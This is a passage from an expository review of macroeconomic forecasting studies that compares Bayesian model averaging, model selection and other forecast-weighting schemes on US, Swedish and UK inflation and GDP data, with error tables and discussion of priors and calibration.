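Four studies from the 2000s built large sets of models and forecast from them using both averaging and selection. Averaging usually had the smaller error in two of the studies, selection usually did in a third, and each did equally often in the fourth, which was the smallest. The two methods' errors mostly differed by a few percent. The choice of model prior, and whether the models included recent values of the outcome, often changed the error by much more.

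### Two tests on Swedish inflation

Jacobson and Karlsson forecast Swedish inflation from 86 candidate series and compared the results with a random walk, which forecasts that inflation will stay at its latest value. Their comparison used only 12 forecasts. Eklund and Karlsson later ran a similar test with 77 Swedish series and 20 quarters of forecasts, from 1999 to 2003. The table shows the RMSEs. For the later test, these are each method's relative RMSE multiplied by the autoregression's RMSE.

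| Test | Quarters ahead | Averaging | Top model | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobson and Karlsson | 4 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 1.30 |
| Jacobson and Karlsson | 8 | 2.95 | 2.72 | 0.63 |
| Eklund and Karlsson | 4 | 1.63 | 1.79 | 1.03 |
| Eklund and Karlsson | 8 | 3.24 | 3.86 | 1.36 |

In the earlier test, averaging's error was 17 percent lower than the top model's at four quarters and 8 percent higher at eight. Neither gap means much, because twelve forecasts made a quarter apart span only about three years, which is about three separate four-quarter periods and fewer than two separate eight-quarter periods. The small number of forecasts also shows in the random walk's error, which halved when the horizon doubled, although forecasts further ahead are normally less accurate. In the later test, its error rose with the horizon.

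Averaging beat the top model at both horizons in the later test, but it lost its advantage over the random walk. At four quarters, its error rose from half to 1.6 times the random walk's. A simple autoregression did better than all three methods in the table, with errors of 0.87 and 1.32.

A change in how Swedish inflation behaved may be part of the reason. Eklund and Karlsson date a low-inflation regime from the start of 1992. All their models let average inflation differ after that date but keep the coefficients on the other predictors the same before and after. When the forecasts began in 1999, more than half of the available data came from before 1992, so those coefficients still largely reflected the earlier regime. Averaging does not remove this problem because all the models share it.

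### Thirty years of US forecasts

Koop and Potter had about 125 forecasts for each outcome and horizon, ten times as many as Jacobson and Karlsson. Koop and Potter forecast growth in a single quarter, such as the one four quarters ahead, instead of average growth over the whole year. This makes it easier to see how far ahead the predictors are useful. For prices, they forecast the change in inflation.

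The table shows each method's RMSE as a percentage of the autoregression's, for c = T and the three model priors described earlier.

| Model prior | Quarters ahead | GDP, averaging | GDP, selection | Inflation, averaging | Inflation, selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all factors | 1 | 171.1 | 181.7 | 120.6 | 131.5 |
| Equal for all factors | 4 | 188.2 | 194.1 | 141.7 | 144.6 |
| Equal for all factors | 8 | 246.3 | 254.2 | 150.9 | 159.8 |
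| Equal for the largest factors | 1 | 94.1 | 96.5 | 91.2 | 93.5 |
| Equal for the largest factors | 4 | 100.1 | 101.5 | 100.8 | 102.4 |
| Equal for the largest factors | 8 | 99.0 | 100.5 | 100.9 | 100.6 |
| Proportional to variation | 1 | 99.5 | 97.6 | 95.1 | 91.2 |
| Proportional to variation | 4 | 100.7 | 101.4 | 99.7 | 105.0 |
| Proportional to variation | 8 | 100.2 | 107.5 | 100.0 | 103.2 |

With the prior on the largest factors, both methods beat the autoregression one quarter ahead. Averaging reduced the GDP error by 5.9 percent, more than one and a half times the 3.5 percent reduction from selection. Koop and Potter call this appreciable, given how hard it is to beat an autoregression.

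They also tried a more conventional method, which keeps the first few factors in order of size and uses the marginal likelihood to decide how many. Its errors one quarter ahead were 94.9 percent for GDP and 92.7 percent for inflation. This was better than selecting from all combinations of the largest factors, and nearly as good as averaging over them. Four quarters ahead, it was slightly better than averaging for both outcomes.

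Beyond one quarter ahead, the factors were almost useless. Koop and Potter suggest that the relationships between the series shift over time and that the outcome's own recent values already contain most of the useful information. With the prior on the largest factors, the model selected for GDP eight quarters ahead contained only 0.4 factors on average. The selected model was therefore just the autoregression at many forecast origins, so comparing it with averaging gives little evidence about how to use a large panel.

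Koop and Potter repeated these tests for four choices of c, giving 72 comparisons between averaging and selection. Averaging had the smaller error in 60 of them and selection in 11, with one tie. The evidence is weaker than this count suggests, because all 72 comparisons use the same two outcomes over the same three decades, and a few unusual quarters could shift dozens of them in the same direction.

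### Is a gain of 2 percent more than luck?

Koop and Potter give no standard error for the gap between averaging and selection, but a rough one is easy to calculate. Take the GDP forecasts one quarter ahead, with the prior on the largest factors. Measure everything in units of averaging's mean squared error, and let d be the gap between the two forecasts in a given quarter. If e is averaging's error, selection's squared error is larger by

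(e + d)² − e² = 2ed + d²

If averaging's forecast error is e and selection's is e + d, their squared errors differ by 2ed + d². When e and d are unrelated, 2ed averages zero, so the mean difference is the average of d². Selection's mean squared error was about 5 percent higher, so the two forecasts typically differed by about 0.23 of averaging's root mean squared error. With averaging's mean squared error scaled to 1, 2ed has a standard deviation of about 0.46, roughly nine times the mean difference of 0.05. Over 125 quarters, the standard error of the mean difference is about 0.04.

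The gain is therefore only about 1.3 standard errors from zero. A gain of this size would need more than 300 quarters of data, or nearly 80 years, to reach two standard errors. This calculation assumes independent errors with constant variance, so it is probably optimistic for a sample that includes both the volatile 1970s and the calm 1990s.

### Why did equal probabilities for all models fail?

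When every factor had a prior inclusion probability of one half, the error in forecasting GDP one quarter ahead was 71 percent higher than the autoregression's with averaging and 82 percent higher with selection. The models were far too large. Koop and Potter had more series and lags than quarters, so the number of available factors was usually one fewer than the number of observations. The expected number of coefficients under this prior was therefore about half the number of observations, however long the sample was.

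The data did not correct this. Averaged over all the forecast origins, the posterior expected number of factors was 47.8, and the selected model had 55, although a typical sample had only about 100 quarters. Under textbook conditions, estimating one useless coefficient for every two observations raises the RMSE by 40 to 50 percent. Choosing the factors that happened to fit the past best raises it further. Averaging helped a little, but nearly all the models in the average also had too many factors. With the prior on the largest factors, the expected number was only 3.4.

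The marginal likelihood strongly favoured the oversized models. In the full sample, the best GDP model under equal probabilities had 118 factors, and its marginal likelihood was about 3 × 10^14 times that of the best model built from the largest factors, a model with three. The logarithm of the marginal likelihood is a model's total log score, a measure of its forecasting record, but the 118-factor model came first in a search over roughly 10^49 possible models, and some models in a set that large have excellent records by luck. When Koop and Potter chose c to maximise the marginal likelihood at each origin, the GDP error was still 73.7 percent above the autoregression's.

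A much looser coefficient prior prevented most of the damage because it penalises large models heavily. With c = K² and equal model probabilities, the expected number of factors for GDP fell to 3.9, and averaging's error one quarter ahead was 102.6 percent of the autoregression's. For inflation, the same figure was 92.4 percent, close to the best results in the table. But the GDP error eight quarters ahead was still 131.0 percent for averaging and 123.4 percent for selection.

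Switching to the better model prior reduced averaging's GDP forecast error by 77 percentage points, from 171.1 to 94.1. Switching from selection to averaging changed the error by 2.4 points under the better prior and 10.6 points under the worse one.

### Did averaging give more honest intervals?

Koop and Potter counted how often the outcome fell within two standard deviations of the forecast, which should happen about 95 percent of the time. The table shows the results for c = T.

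| Outcome and model prior | Quarters ahead | Averaging | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, equal for all factors | 1 | 58.3% | 39.4% |
| GDP, equal for all factors | 8 | 37.5% | 21.7% |
| GDP, equal for the largest factors | 1 | 96.1% | 95.3% |
| GDP, equal for the largest factors | 8 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Inflation, equal for all factors | 1 | 63.0% | 26.8% |
| Inflation, equal for the largest factors | 1 | 88.2% | 86.6% |
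| Inflation, equal for the largest factors | 8 | 89.2% | 87.5% |

The oversized models fit the past so closely that they greatly underestimated future errors. Averaging widened the intervals by adding the differences between models. For inflation, this more than doubled the coverage, but the 95 percent intervals still contained the outcome only 63 percent of the time.

With the better prior, averaging had almost no room to improve coverage. For GDP, the difference between 95.3 and 96.1 percent is one quarter out of about 125, and for one-quarter-ahead inflation forecasts the difference is two quarters. Both methods' inflation intervals were too narrow. Regressions with a constant error variance cannot widen their intervals quickly when inflation becomes more volatile, and averaging over many such regressions does not change that.

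### Why did selection win under the third prior?

When a factor's prior probability of inclusion was proportional to the variation it captures, selection had a smaller error than averaging one quarter ahead, by 1.9 points for GDP and 3.9 for inflation. Selection also had the smaller error at this horizon in seven of the eight combinations of outcome and c. This prior always includes the first factor and gives most of the others a very low probability of inclusion. Koop and Potter found that the first factor did not always improve the forecasts, while some factors that capture very little variation sometimes did.

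This prior does not seem to have been used to select the models. In the full sample with c = T, the posterior expected number of factors for GDP was 2.2, but the selected model had five. Because the factors are uncorrelated, the most probable model should contain roughly those with inclusion probabilities above one half. Five such factors would bring the expected number to at least 2.5, or 3 if the first is certain to be included. The numbers make more sense if Koop and Potter chose the model with the highest marginal likelihood, as their abstract describes, without multiplying by the prior.

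If so, selection used equal prior probabilities for the models that the search visited, while averaging used the restrictive prior. The result would then be better evidence against the prior than against averaging. The extra freedom also hurt selection's forecasts further ahead. At eight quarters, its GDP error was 107.5 percent of the autoregression's, compared with 100.2 percent for averaging.

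### Three panels and eight comparisons

Eklund and Karlsson worked mainly with the original series, so their models contain recognisable predictors that are often highly correlated. Besides the Swedish panel, they used 146 monthly US series, with forecasts from 1989 to 1998, and 161 quarterly US series, with forecasts from 1981 to 2000. They set c = K² and chose θ so that the prior expected about 8 to 11 predictors. This avoids the very large regressions that made Koop and Potter's first version fail. Each chain ran for five million steps, so sampling error in the search is unlikely to explain much of the results.

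The table shows RMSEs relative to an autoregression over each full forecast period. The last column gives results for a conventional regression on a few factors, with the number of factors and the lags chosen using BIC.

| Outcome and horizon | Averaging | Top model | Median probability model | Factor regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US monthly prices, 6 months | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| US monthly prices, 12 months | 1.21 | 1.25 | 1.23 | 0.95 |
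| US quarterly prices, 4 quarters | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| US quarterly prices, 8 quarters | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.74 |
| US GDP, 4 quarters | 1.21 | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
| US GDP, 8 quarters | 1.04 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Swedish inflation, 4 quarters | 1.87 | 2.05 | 2.13 | 1.21 |
| Swedish inflation, 8 quarters | 2.45 | 2.91 | 2.59 | 1.05 |

Averaging beat the top model in seven of the eight comparisons, and its RMSE was typically about 6 percent lower. Eight independent tosses of a fair coin would produce seven or more wins with a probability of about 3.5 percent, but these comparisons are not independent, because each outcome appears at two horizons and US consumer prices appear in two panels. The largest US gain, 16 percent for prices eight quarters ahead, comes from 80 overlapping forecasts that cover only ten separate two-year periods. By the same rough calculation as before,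 that gain is about one standard error from zero.

There is a better reason to believe the pattern. For any outcome y, whatever produced it, the averaged forecast must satisfy

(y − f̄)² ≤ Σ p(j) [y − f(j)]²

The left side is averaging's squared error, and the right side is the weighted average of the individual models' squared errors. Averaging can therefore lose to the top model only if the top model's squared error is smaller than the weighted average of the other models' squared errors. In these tests the top model often did not forecast better than its closest rivals, and among the leading models, posterior probability was almost no guide to which would be most accurate. The third most probable model had a smaller error than the top model in five of the eight comparisons, and the second most probable did in three.

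GDP four quarters ahead is the exception. The top model's relative RMSE was 1.11, compared with 1.21 for averaging and 1.31 and 1.27 for the second and third models. The top model also beat averaging in all four five-year sub-periods, so its advantage did not come from a single unusual recession. But both methods were less accurate than the autoregression.

Eklund and Karlsson repeated the comparison with 20 factors as the candidates. Averaging beat the top model in all eight cases when the candidates also included lags of the outcome, and in six of eight when they did not. One of its two losses was by 1.0111 to 1.0107.

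### Why did averaging often lose to an autoregression?

Averaging over the original predictors beat the autoregression only for quarterly US prices, and its relative accuracy changed sharply over time. For monthly US prices six months ahead, its relative RMSE was 0.82 from 1989 to mid-1991 and 0.90 over the next two and a half years, but 1.96 and 1.80 in the two remaining sub-periods.

Most of that jump came from the benchmark autoregression, whose RMSE fell by more than 60 percent between the first and third periods as inflation became easier to forecast from its own past. Averaging's RMSE fell by only about 10 percent. Averaging still relied on predictors that had been useful in a more turbulent period. The comparison for quarterly US prices also depends on the period. The years from 1981 to 1985, when inflation fell steeply, account for about 60 percent of the autoregression's total squared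 error at four quarters and 70 percent at eight.

Including the outcome's lags made a larger difference than averaging did. For monthly US prices six months ahead, a conventional factor regression had a relative RMSE of 1.47 without lags of inflation and 0.90 with them. Averaging over factor models had a relative RMSE of 1.49 without lags and 1.22 when they were added as candidates, treated like any other predictor. With c = K² the penalty for each added predictor is severe, so the average may drop lags that an autoregression would keep, which would help to explain why its error remained higher. Koop and Potter avoid this risk by putting the same lags in every model.

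The conventional factor regression with lags beat averaging over the original predictors in seven of the eight comparisons. This result matters more to a forecaster than how averaging compares with the top model, because the factor regression is also much easier to compute. It shows that the set of candidate models can matter more than their weights.

### Did the median probability model do better?

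Eklund and Karlsson write that the median probability model had a smaller error than the top model in only 47 percent of all cases. Their tables show a slightly better record. Across full periods and sub-periods, it had the smaller error in 56 of 108 comparisons and tied in eight. The 47 percent figure is close to the record for the sub-periods alone, 40 out of 84.

The overall percentage hides a difference between the original series and factors. Over the full forecast periods, the median probability model beat the top model in only three of eight comparisons with the original predictors, but in 13 of 16 with factors. This is roughly what one would expect from Barbieri and Berger's theorem, because it assumes uncorrelated predictors. Many of the wins with factors were tiny, though, such as 1.5283 against 1.5288, because the two models usually contained nearly the same factors.

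With the original series, the median probability model could be much worse than the top model. For GDP four quarters ahead, its relative RMSE was 1.32, compared with 1.11 for the top model. This may be because the median probability rule can leave out near-duplicate series altogether. Averaging over the original predictors beat the median probability model in seven of eight cases and lost the other, GDP eight quarters ahead, by less than 0.001. These results therefore give a forecaster who has to use one model no strong reason to prefer either selection rule when the predictors are correlated.

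### A test that selection won

Korobilis (2008), in *Forecasting in vector autoregressions with many predictors*, found that selection forecast better than averaging. The test used 132 monthly US series from 1960 to 2003, eight of which were the outcomes, including personal income, unemployment, a short-term interest rate and three price indexes. Korobilis summarised the other 124 series in ten factors, then let each outcome depend on 13 months of values of all the outcomes and factors. Each equation therefore had more than 200 candidate predictors, and a predictor could enter some equations but not others.

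Korobilis used stochastic search variable selection. Averaging used the coefficients from all the draws, while selection kept only predictors with inclusion probabilities above one half. Selection therefore used a version of the median probability model, not the model with the highest posterior probability.

A smaller example in the paper, with the original series as candidates, shows how averaging and selection differ. The gap between the ten-year bond yield and the central bank's policy rate had an inclusion probability of 0.86 in the equation for consumer prices, and total employment had an inclusion probability of 0.43 in the equation for unemployment. Averaging uses the interest rate gap in 86 percent of the draws and employment in 43 percent, while selection always uses the interest rate gap and never uses employment.

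The forecasts ran from 1983 to 2003. The table shows each method's RMSE as a percentage of the RMSE from a vector autoregression with seven lags and no factors, averaged over the eight outcomes. The last column shows a version in which BIC chose the predictors. The middle horizon is six months in the paper's text but four in its table of results.

| Horizon | Averaging | Selection | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
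| 1 month | 97.5 | 93.5 | 100.4 |
| 6 months | 96.9 | 92.9 | 98.4 |
| 12 months | 96.4 | 93.3 | 99.8 |

Selection had the smaller error in 17 of the 24 combinations of outcome and horizon, averaging had the smaller error in five, and two were ties. For the consumer spending deflator, a price index, selection's error one month ahead was 91 percent of the benchmark's and averaging's was 109 percent. For industrial production a year ahead, averaging's error was 92 percent of the benchmark's and selection's was 99 percent. Several of the eight outcomes move closely together, so the 24 results provide much less evidence than 24 independent ones would. The benchmark is also fairly weak because it estimates 57 coefficients per equation, and Korobilis acknowledges that a simple autoregression with two lags would have been the more usual choice. Selection's 93.5 percent is therefore not comparable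 with Koop and Potter's 94.1.

The likely explanation again involves the prior. Korobilis gave every predictor an inclusion probability of one half, and the prior for included coefficients had a standard deviation of 70, which leaves them almost unshrunk. A useless predictor with a posterior inclusion probability of 0.2 then keeps about a fifth of its estimated coefficient in the average. One such remnant does little harm, but averaging with 200 candidates can leave many of them, whereas selection sets them all to zero.

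This also helps to reconcile Korobilis's result with Koop and Potter's. With Koop and Potter's equal model probabilities, selection kept more factors than the average did, 55 compared with 47.8, and had the larger error. Korobilis's selected models usually had no more than five lagged factors for each outcome. When a prior allows too many predictors, the method that removes more of them is likely to forecast better. A lower prior inclusion probability would also have shrunk the remnants of those predictors in Korobilis's average, and might have removed selection's advantage.

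A related study suggests that this advantage may depend on the period. *Inducing Sparsity and Shrinkage in Time-Varying Parameter Models* (2019) compares forecasts before and after setting small estimated coefficients to zero. Removing these coefficients often improved accuracy over the whole test period, with the largest gains in models of 20 variables. In recessions, however, forecasts that kept them tended to be better. Korobilis reports only averages over two decades that included two short recessions, so a similar weakness would be hard to see in those results.

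### What about more recent data?

All four tests end by 2003, before the financial crisis, the pandemic and the inflation of 2021 and 2022. Giannone and colleagues used data up to 2014, and Gruber and Kastner used data up to early 2020, but neither study compared averaging over subsets of predictors with a top model of unrestricted size.

*Bayesian model averaging for VAR models* (Błażejowski, Kufel and Kwiatkowski, 2026) makes vector autoregressions easier to average by presenting an implementation for the econometrics program gretl. An online summary of the paper says that the method improves predictive accuracy, but gives no error figures, data or forecast period. This is too little evidence to weigh against Korobilis's contrary result, which also concerns vector autoregressions.

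Rerunning Koop and Potter's test on the years from 2004 to 2025 would be worthwhile but not conclusive on its own. With only 88 quarters, a gain as large as the one for GDP would be only about 1.1 standard errors from zero. The collapse and rebound of GDP in 2020 would dominate the RMSE, so which method did better could depend on two quarters that none of the models could have foreseen. A more informative test would forecast several dozen series from FRED-QD, use the vintages available at each date, and report results with and without 2020. It should also give averaging and selection the same model prior and include the same lags of the outcome in every model.

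## Are posterior probabilities good weights for combining forecasts?

A posterior probability measures how likely a model is to be true, assuming that one of the listed models is. A forecaster wants the weights that make the combined forecast most accurate. Posterior probabilities are those weights if the assumption holds. When it fails, as in the earlier example of two incomplete models of growth, the posterior can concentrate on one model even though a mixture would forecast better.

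Posterior probabilities also depend heavily on fit to past data. The log scores that make up the marginal likelihood start before the model has been fitted to any data, so the early ones depend mostly on the prior. Andersson and Karlsson (2007) argue in *Bayesian Forecast Combination for VAR Models* that with the loose default priors common in large model sets, the marginal likelihood essentially measures in-sample fit.

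### Other ways to set the weights

The simplest alternative gives each of N models a weight of 1/N. Equal weights need no estimation and have a good record in economics, but they cannot always be best. Wright (2003), in *Forecasting U.S. Inflation by Bayesian Model Averaging*, points out that a forecaster could average the first two forecasts and add the result to the list. Equal weights on the longer list would put unequal weights on the original forecasts.

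Information-criterion weights depend on each model's fit and size. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) for a model with k coefficients is −2 times its maximised log-likelihood plus 2k, and the weights are

wᵢ = exp(−Δᵢ/2) / Σ exp(−Δⱼ/2)

where Δᵢ is the gap between model i's AIC and the lowest AIC in the set. Differences in AIC estimate how much further one model is from the truth than another, so the weights do not require any model to be true, as Kapetanios, Labhard and Price (2005), in *Forecasting using Bayesian and information theoretic model averaging*, stress. Replacing AIC with BIC gives the approximate posterior probabilities described earlier. If all the models have the same number of coefficients, the two criteria give identical weights.

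Eklund and Karlsson (2005), in *Forecast Combination and Model Averaging using Predictive Measures*, proposed weights based on the predictive likelihood. The forecaster splits the sample into an early training part and a later hold-out part, and uses

wᵢ ∝ p(Mᵢ) × p(hold-out data | training data, Mᵢ)

The second term is the marginal likelihood of the whole sample divided by that of the training part, under the same prior. It therefore leaves out the early scores, which depend most on the prior. The split affects only the weights, and each model's forecast still uses all the data. The split also makes flat priors on the coefficients usable, provided there are enough training data to estimate every model.

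The hold-out part has to be long. According to Andersson and Karlsson, the original simulations supported holding out about 70 percent of the data. In their own simulations, with samples of 100 observations, only one of the additional variables belonged in the true model. When they scored forecasts one step ahead, models containing that variable received 79 percent of the weight with 30 hold-out observations and 92 percent with 70. When they scored forecasts eight steps ahead, the figures were only 31 and 28 percent, not far above the 20 percent for models containing the most heavily weighted irrelevant variable. Long-range forecasts are so uncertain that their accuracy barely distinguishes good models from bad ones.

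Andersson and Karlsson had a further reason to use the predictive likelihood. They were combining vector autoregressions, whose marginal likelihood measures how well the model fits all its dependent variables together. Adding a dependent variable can raise or lower the marginal likelihood without changing the GDP forecasts. The predictive likelihood can be calculated for GDP alone.

Optimal pools, which John Geweke and Gianni Amisano proposed in a paper published in 2011, choose the weights jointly. Let pᵢ(yₜ) be the density that model i gave to the outcome in period t, using only earlier data. The forecaster picks weights that are not negative, add up to one, and maximise

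Σₜ ln[w₁p₁(yₜ) + w₂p₂(yₜ) + … + w_N p_N(yₜ)]

This is the log score that the combination would have had in the past. Statisticians call the same idea stacking and usually apply it with cross-validation instead of a sequence of past forecasts.

### Two wrong models

Suppose model A gave the outcome a density of 0.4 in 60 of the last 100 quarters and 0.1 in the other 40, while model B gave it 0.1 in those 60 and 0.4 in the other 40. Neither model is right, but each is useful in the quarters when the other forecasts poorly.

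Model A's total log score is higher by 20 × ln 4, or 27.7. With equal prior probabilities, the posterior odds in its favour are therefore about a trillion to one, and Bayesian model averaging ignores B. A pool with weight w on A has a log score of

60 ln(0.1 + 0.3w) + 40 ln(0.4 − 0.3w)

which is highest at w = 2/3.

| Weights | Weight on A | Total log score |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior probabilities | 1.00 | −147.1 |
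| Equal | 0.50 | −138.6 |
| Optimal pool | 0.67 | −136.6 |

If the pattern continues, the posterior odds become even more extreme, while the best pool still puts a third of its weight on B. Equal weights capture most of the gain without any estimation, which helps explain why they are hard to beat.

AIC weights don't solve this problem, because the gap in AIC also grows with the sample. Predictive-likelihood weights don't solve it either. If the log odds between two models are 10 over the whole sample, leaving out the first 30 percent reduces them to about 7, which still means odds of about 1,100 to one.

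### Did posterior weights beat equal weights on US inflation?

Wright compared the two weighting schemes on quarterly US data, forecasting inflation from 1971 to 2003. Each of the 93 models used one predictor and past inflation. Every model's forecast used ordinary least squares coefficients under both schemes, so any difference in accuracy came from the weights.

The posterior weights were much gentler than those in earlier sections. Wright tried values of c from 0.5 to 20, instead of the thousands that c = K² would imply with 93 predictors. To allow for overlapping errors, Wright's formula also divides the number of observations by the forecast horizon h, so model i's weight is proportional to

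[1 − Rᵢ² × c/(1 + c)]^(−T/(2h))

when all the models are the same size and the variables are measured from their averages. The table applies this and other formulas to two models with R² values of 0.30 and 0.25, for 100 observations and a horizon of four quarters.

| Weights | Odds in favour of the better-fitting model |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1 |
| Wright, c = 2 | 1.7 |
| Wright, c = 5 | 2.0 |
| Wright, c = 20 | 2.2 |
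| Usual g-prior formula, c = 100 | 29 |
| AIC | 31 |

Wright's weights are therefore closer to equal weights than to the usual posterior probabilities. The next table shows the results for forecasts four quarters ahead, converted from squared errors to relative RMSE. The benchmark is an autoregression with only one lag, which is fairly easy to beat.

| Inflation measure | Equal weights | c = 2 | c = 5 | c = 20 |
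|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer prices | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Core consumer prices | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| GDP deflator | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Consumer spending deflator | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

With c = 5, posterior weights reduced the RMSE by 2 to 4 percent compared with equal weights, and they did better both before and after 1987. The largest value of c gave the best results at this horizon but was less reliable elsewhere. For core inflation one quarter ahead, its relative RMSE was 1.02, compared with 0.98 for equal weights. Wright preferred c = 2 or c = 5 after seeing all the results, which a forecaster in 1971 could not have seen.

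Wright also counted how often each combination came closer to actual inflation. With 130 forecasts that overlap for four quarters, a method has to be closer about 64 percent of the time to pass a 10 percent significance test. Posterior weights with c of 5 or less generally passed at horizons of three quarters or more. Wright (2009) also concludes in the journal version, *Forecasting US inflation by Bayesian model averaging*, that these weights "generally" beat equal weights.

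The gain was smaller when Wright used only the 23 models based on asset prices, which agencies do not revise. For consumer prices four quarters ahead, the relative RMSE was 0.94 with c = 5 and 0.95 with equal weights. This may be because asset prices contain less information about inflation, or because using revised figures for the other series made the larger set look better than it should have.

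Wright's inflation results are evidence for mildly unequal weights on small models. They are little evidence on whether posterior probabilities over all 2^93 models are good weights, because Wright did not average over all subsets of the predictors. A separate study of exchange rates did average over all subsets, and its forecasts were no better than those from one-predictor models, and perhaps slightly worse.

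### UK inflation and the risk of concentrated weights

Kapetanios and colleagues ran a similar test on UK consumer price inflation, with 58 one-predictor models and an autoregression. They also included AIC weights and a regression on five factors. The table shows relative RMSEs for models with one lag.

| Forecast period | Quarters ahead | Equal weights | Posterior, c = 20 | AIC weights | Five factors |
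|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–1997 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 1990–1997 | 4 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 1990–1997 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| 1997–2004 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.16 |
| 1997–2004 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1997–2004 | 8 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.94 |

AIC weights had the lowest error in four of the six rows, often by a wide margin. Nearly all the models have the same number of coefficients, so the AIC penalty hardly matters here. AIC weights differ from the posterior weights mainly because they are more concentrated. From 1997 to 2004, AIC averaging was close to selecting a single model, with an average of 85 percent of the weight on weekly hours in manufacturing. The posterior with c = 20 gave that predictor 11 percent.

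Weighting by AIC was risky, but it improved forecasts at long horizons. Two quarters ahead in the same period, the AIC-weighted forecast had an error 26 percent above the autoregression's. When the models had two lags instead of one, the AIC-weighted forecast's relative RMSE five quarters ahead was 1.08, compared with 0.87 for posterior weights. Eight quarters ahead, the 27 percent gain from AIC weights was not statistically significant at the 10 percent level, although the 13 percent gain from posterior weights was. Each forecast period lasts only seven years, so one predictor that happened to track inflation could account for much of AIC's advantage.

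The factor regression's poor results are more surprising, because Kapetanios and colleagues computed the factors from the full sample, including data from after each forecast, which should have helped the regression.

They also simulated data from a model with five predictors and forecast it using only one-predictor models. With 50 observations, forecasting one period ahead, the model with the lowest AIC had an RMSE of 4.67, compared with 4.37 for AIC-weighted averaging and 4.34 for equal weights. With 100 observations, the figures were 4.34, 4.27 and 4.33. Selection trailed both averages by more in the shorter sample, where it is harder to tell which of the misspecified models is best.

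### Which weights give honest probabilities?

Rossi and Sekhposyan (2014), in *Evaluating predictive densities of US output growth and inflation*, tested whether forecast probabilities matched what happened. For each forecast, they calculated the forecast probability of an outcome at or below the actual one. If the forecasts are well calibrated, these values are spread evenly between zero and one. For example, outcomes in the bottom tenth of the forecast distribution should occur a tenth of the time.

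The forecasts use US data up to 2010, and each model was estimated on the latest 40 quarters. The table gives p-values from the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to errors in the tails. A low p-value is evidence of poor calibration. Each one-year figure is the lowest p-value from four separate tests, so it counts as a rejection at the 5 percent level only if it is below about 0.0125.

| Combination | Growth, 1 quarter | Inflation, 1 quarter | Growth, 1 year | Inflation, 1 year |
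|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights, one-predictor models | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Posterior weights, one-predictor models | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Same weights, least squares coefficients | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| Posterior weights, all subsets | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Forecasts of growth one quarter ahead were better calibrated with equal weights, and forecasts of inflation with posterior weights. The second and third rows use the same weights but treat the coefficients differently, and that difference alone changed the inflation result from a pass to a clear failure. The way each model produces its forecast can therefore matter as much as the way the forecasts are combined.

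Averaging over all subsets did badly, but the result is evidence against this particular set-up more than against all-subset averaging in general. Rossi and Sekhposyan tested it under hard conditions: c = 1, 32 candidate predictors for 40 observations, and an MC3 run of only 10,000 steps, including 1,000 of burn-in. Their printed formula also multiplies each visit to a model by the model's posterior probability. If their program did the same, it applied the posterior probabilities twice and gave the most probable models too much weight.

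A well-calibrated forecast can still be inaccurate. A forecaster who always reports the historical distribution of growth could pass the test in a stable economy without knowing anything specific to the next quarter. Rossi and Sekhposyan did not compare log scores, so their results do not show which combination was most informative.

Kapetanios and colleagues also tested calibration and found that AIC weights did best, but they averaged the models' quantiles instead of their densities. If two models forecast 1 and 3 percent, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, an equal mixture of the densities has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Averaging the quantiles gives 1.0, because it leaves out the disagreement between the models. This may have made the more evenly weighted combinations too narrow and made AIC weights look better.

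### Averaging is a form of shrinkage

When predictors are uncorrelated, the choice of weights over models reduces to a simpler choice: how much of each least squares coefficient to keep. Stock and Watson (2004), in *An Empirical Comparison of Methods for Forecasting Using Many Predictors*, show that several methods then give forecasts of the form

forecast = Σ s(tᵢ) × bᵢ × xᵢ

where bᵢ is the least squares coefficient on predictor i, tᵢ is its t-statistic, and s is the fraction kept. Only s differs between methods. For Bayesian model averaging with a g-prior,

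s(t) = [c/(1 + c)] × π(t)

where π(t) is the posterior inclusion probability of a predictor with that t-statistic. The first part is the g-prior's usual shrinkage, and the second shrinks weak predictors more than strong ones.

The table gives the fraction kept by four methods, with 130 predictors and θ = ½ for the two versions of averaging. BIC selection assumes 360 observations. Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, draws many artificial samples from the data, drops insignificant predictors in each, and averages the resulting forecasts.

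| Method | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by BIC | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Averaging, c = K² | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.96 |
| Averaging, c = 1 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Bagging, 5 percent test | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

With c = K², averaging is a smoothed version of selection. With c = 1, it is closer to ridge regression, which keeps every predictor and shrinks all their coefficients by the same proportion when the predictors are uncorrelated and have the same variance. Averaging and shrinkage therefore lie on a continuum in this setting, and the prior determines where a forecast falls on it.

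Stock and Watson prove that the formula holds approximately in large samples even when the errors are not normal. A forecaster can therefore use it to see how averaging works when its assumptions fail, as they do for forecasts several months ahead.

With uncorrelated predictors, equal weights on all subsets halve every coefficient, because each predictor is in half of the models, while equal weights on K one-predictor models keep only 1/K of each coefficient. But if the predictors are near-copies of one another, every one-predictor model makes almost the same forecast, so the average keeps the whole effect. In a macroeconomic panel, equal weights on one-predictor models therefore preserve movements that many series share and almost remove those specific to one series, much as a regression on the largest factor would.

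### How did averaging compare with factors and bagging?

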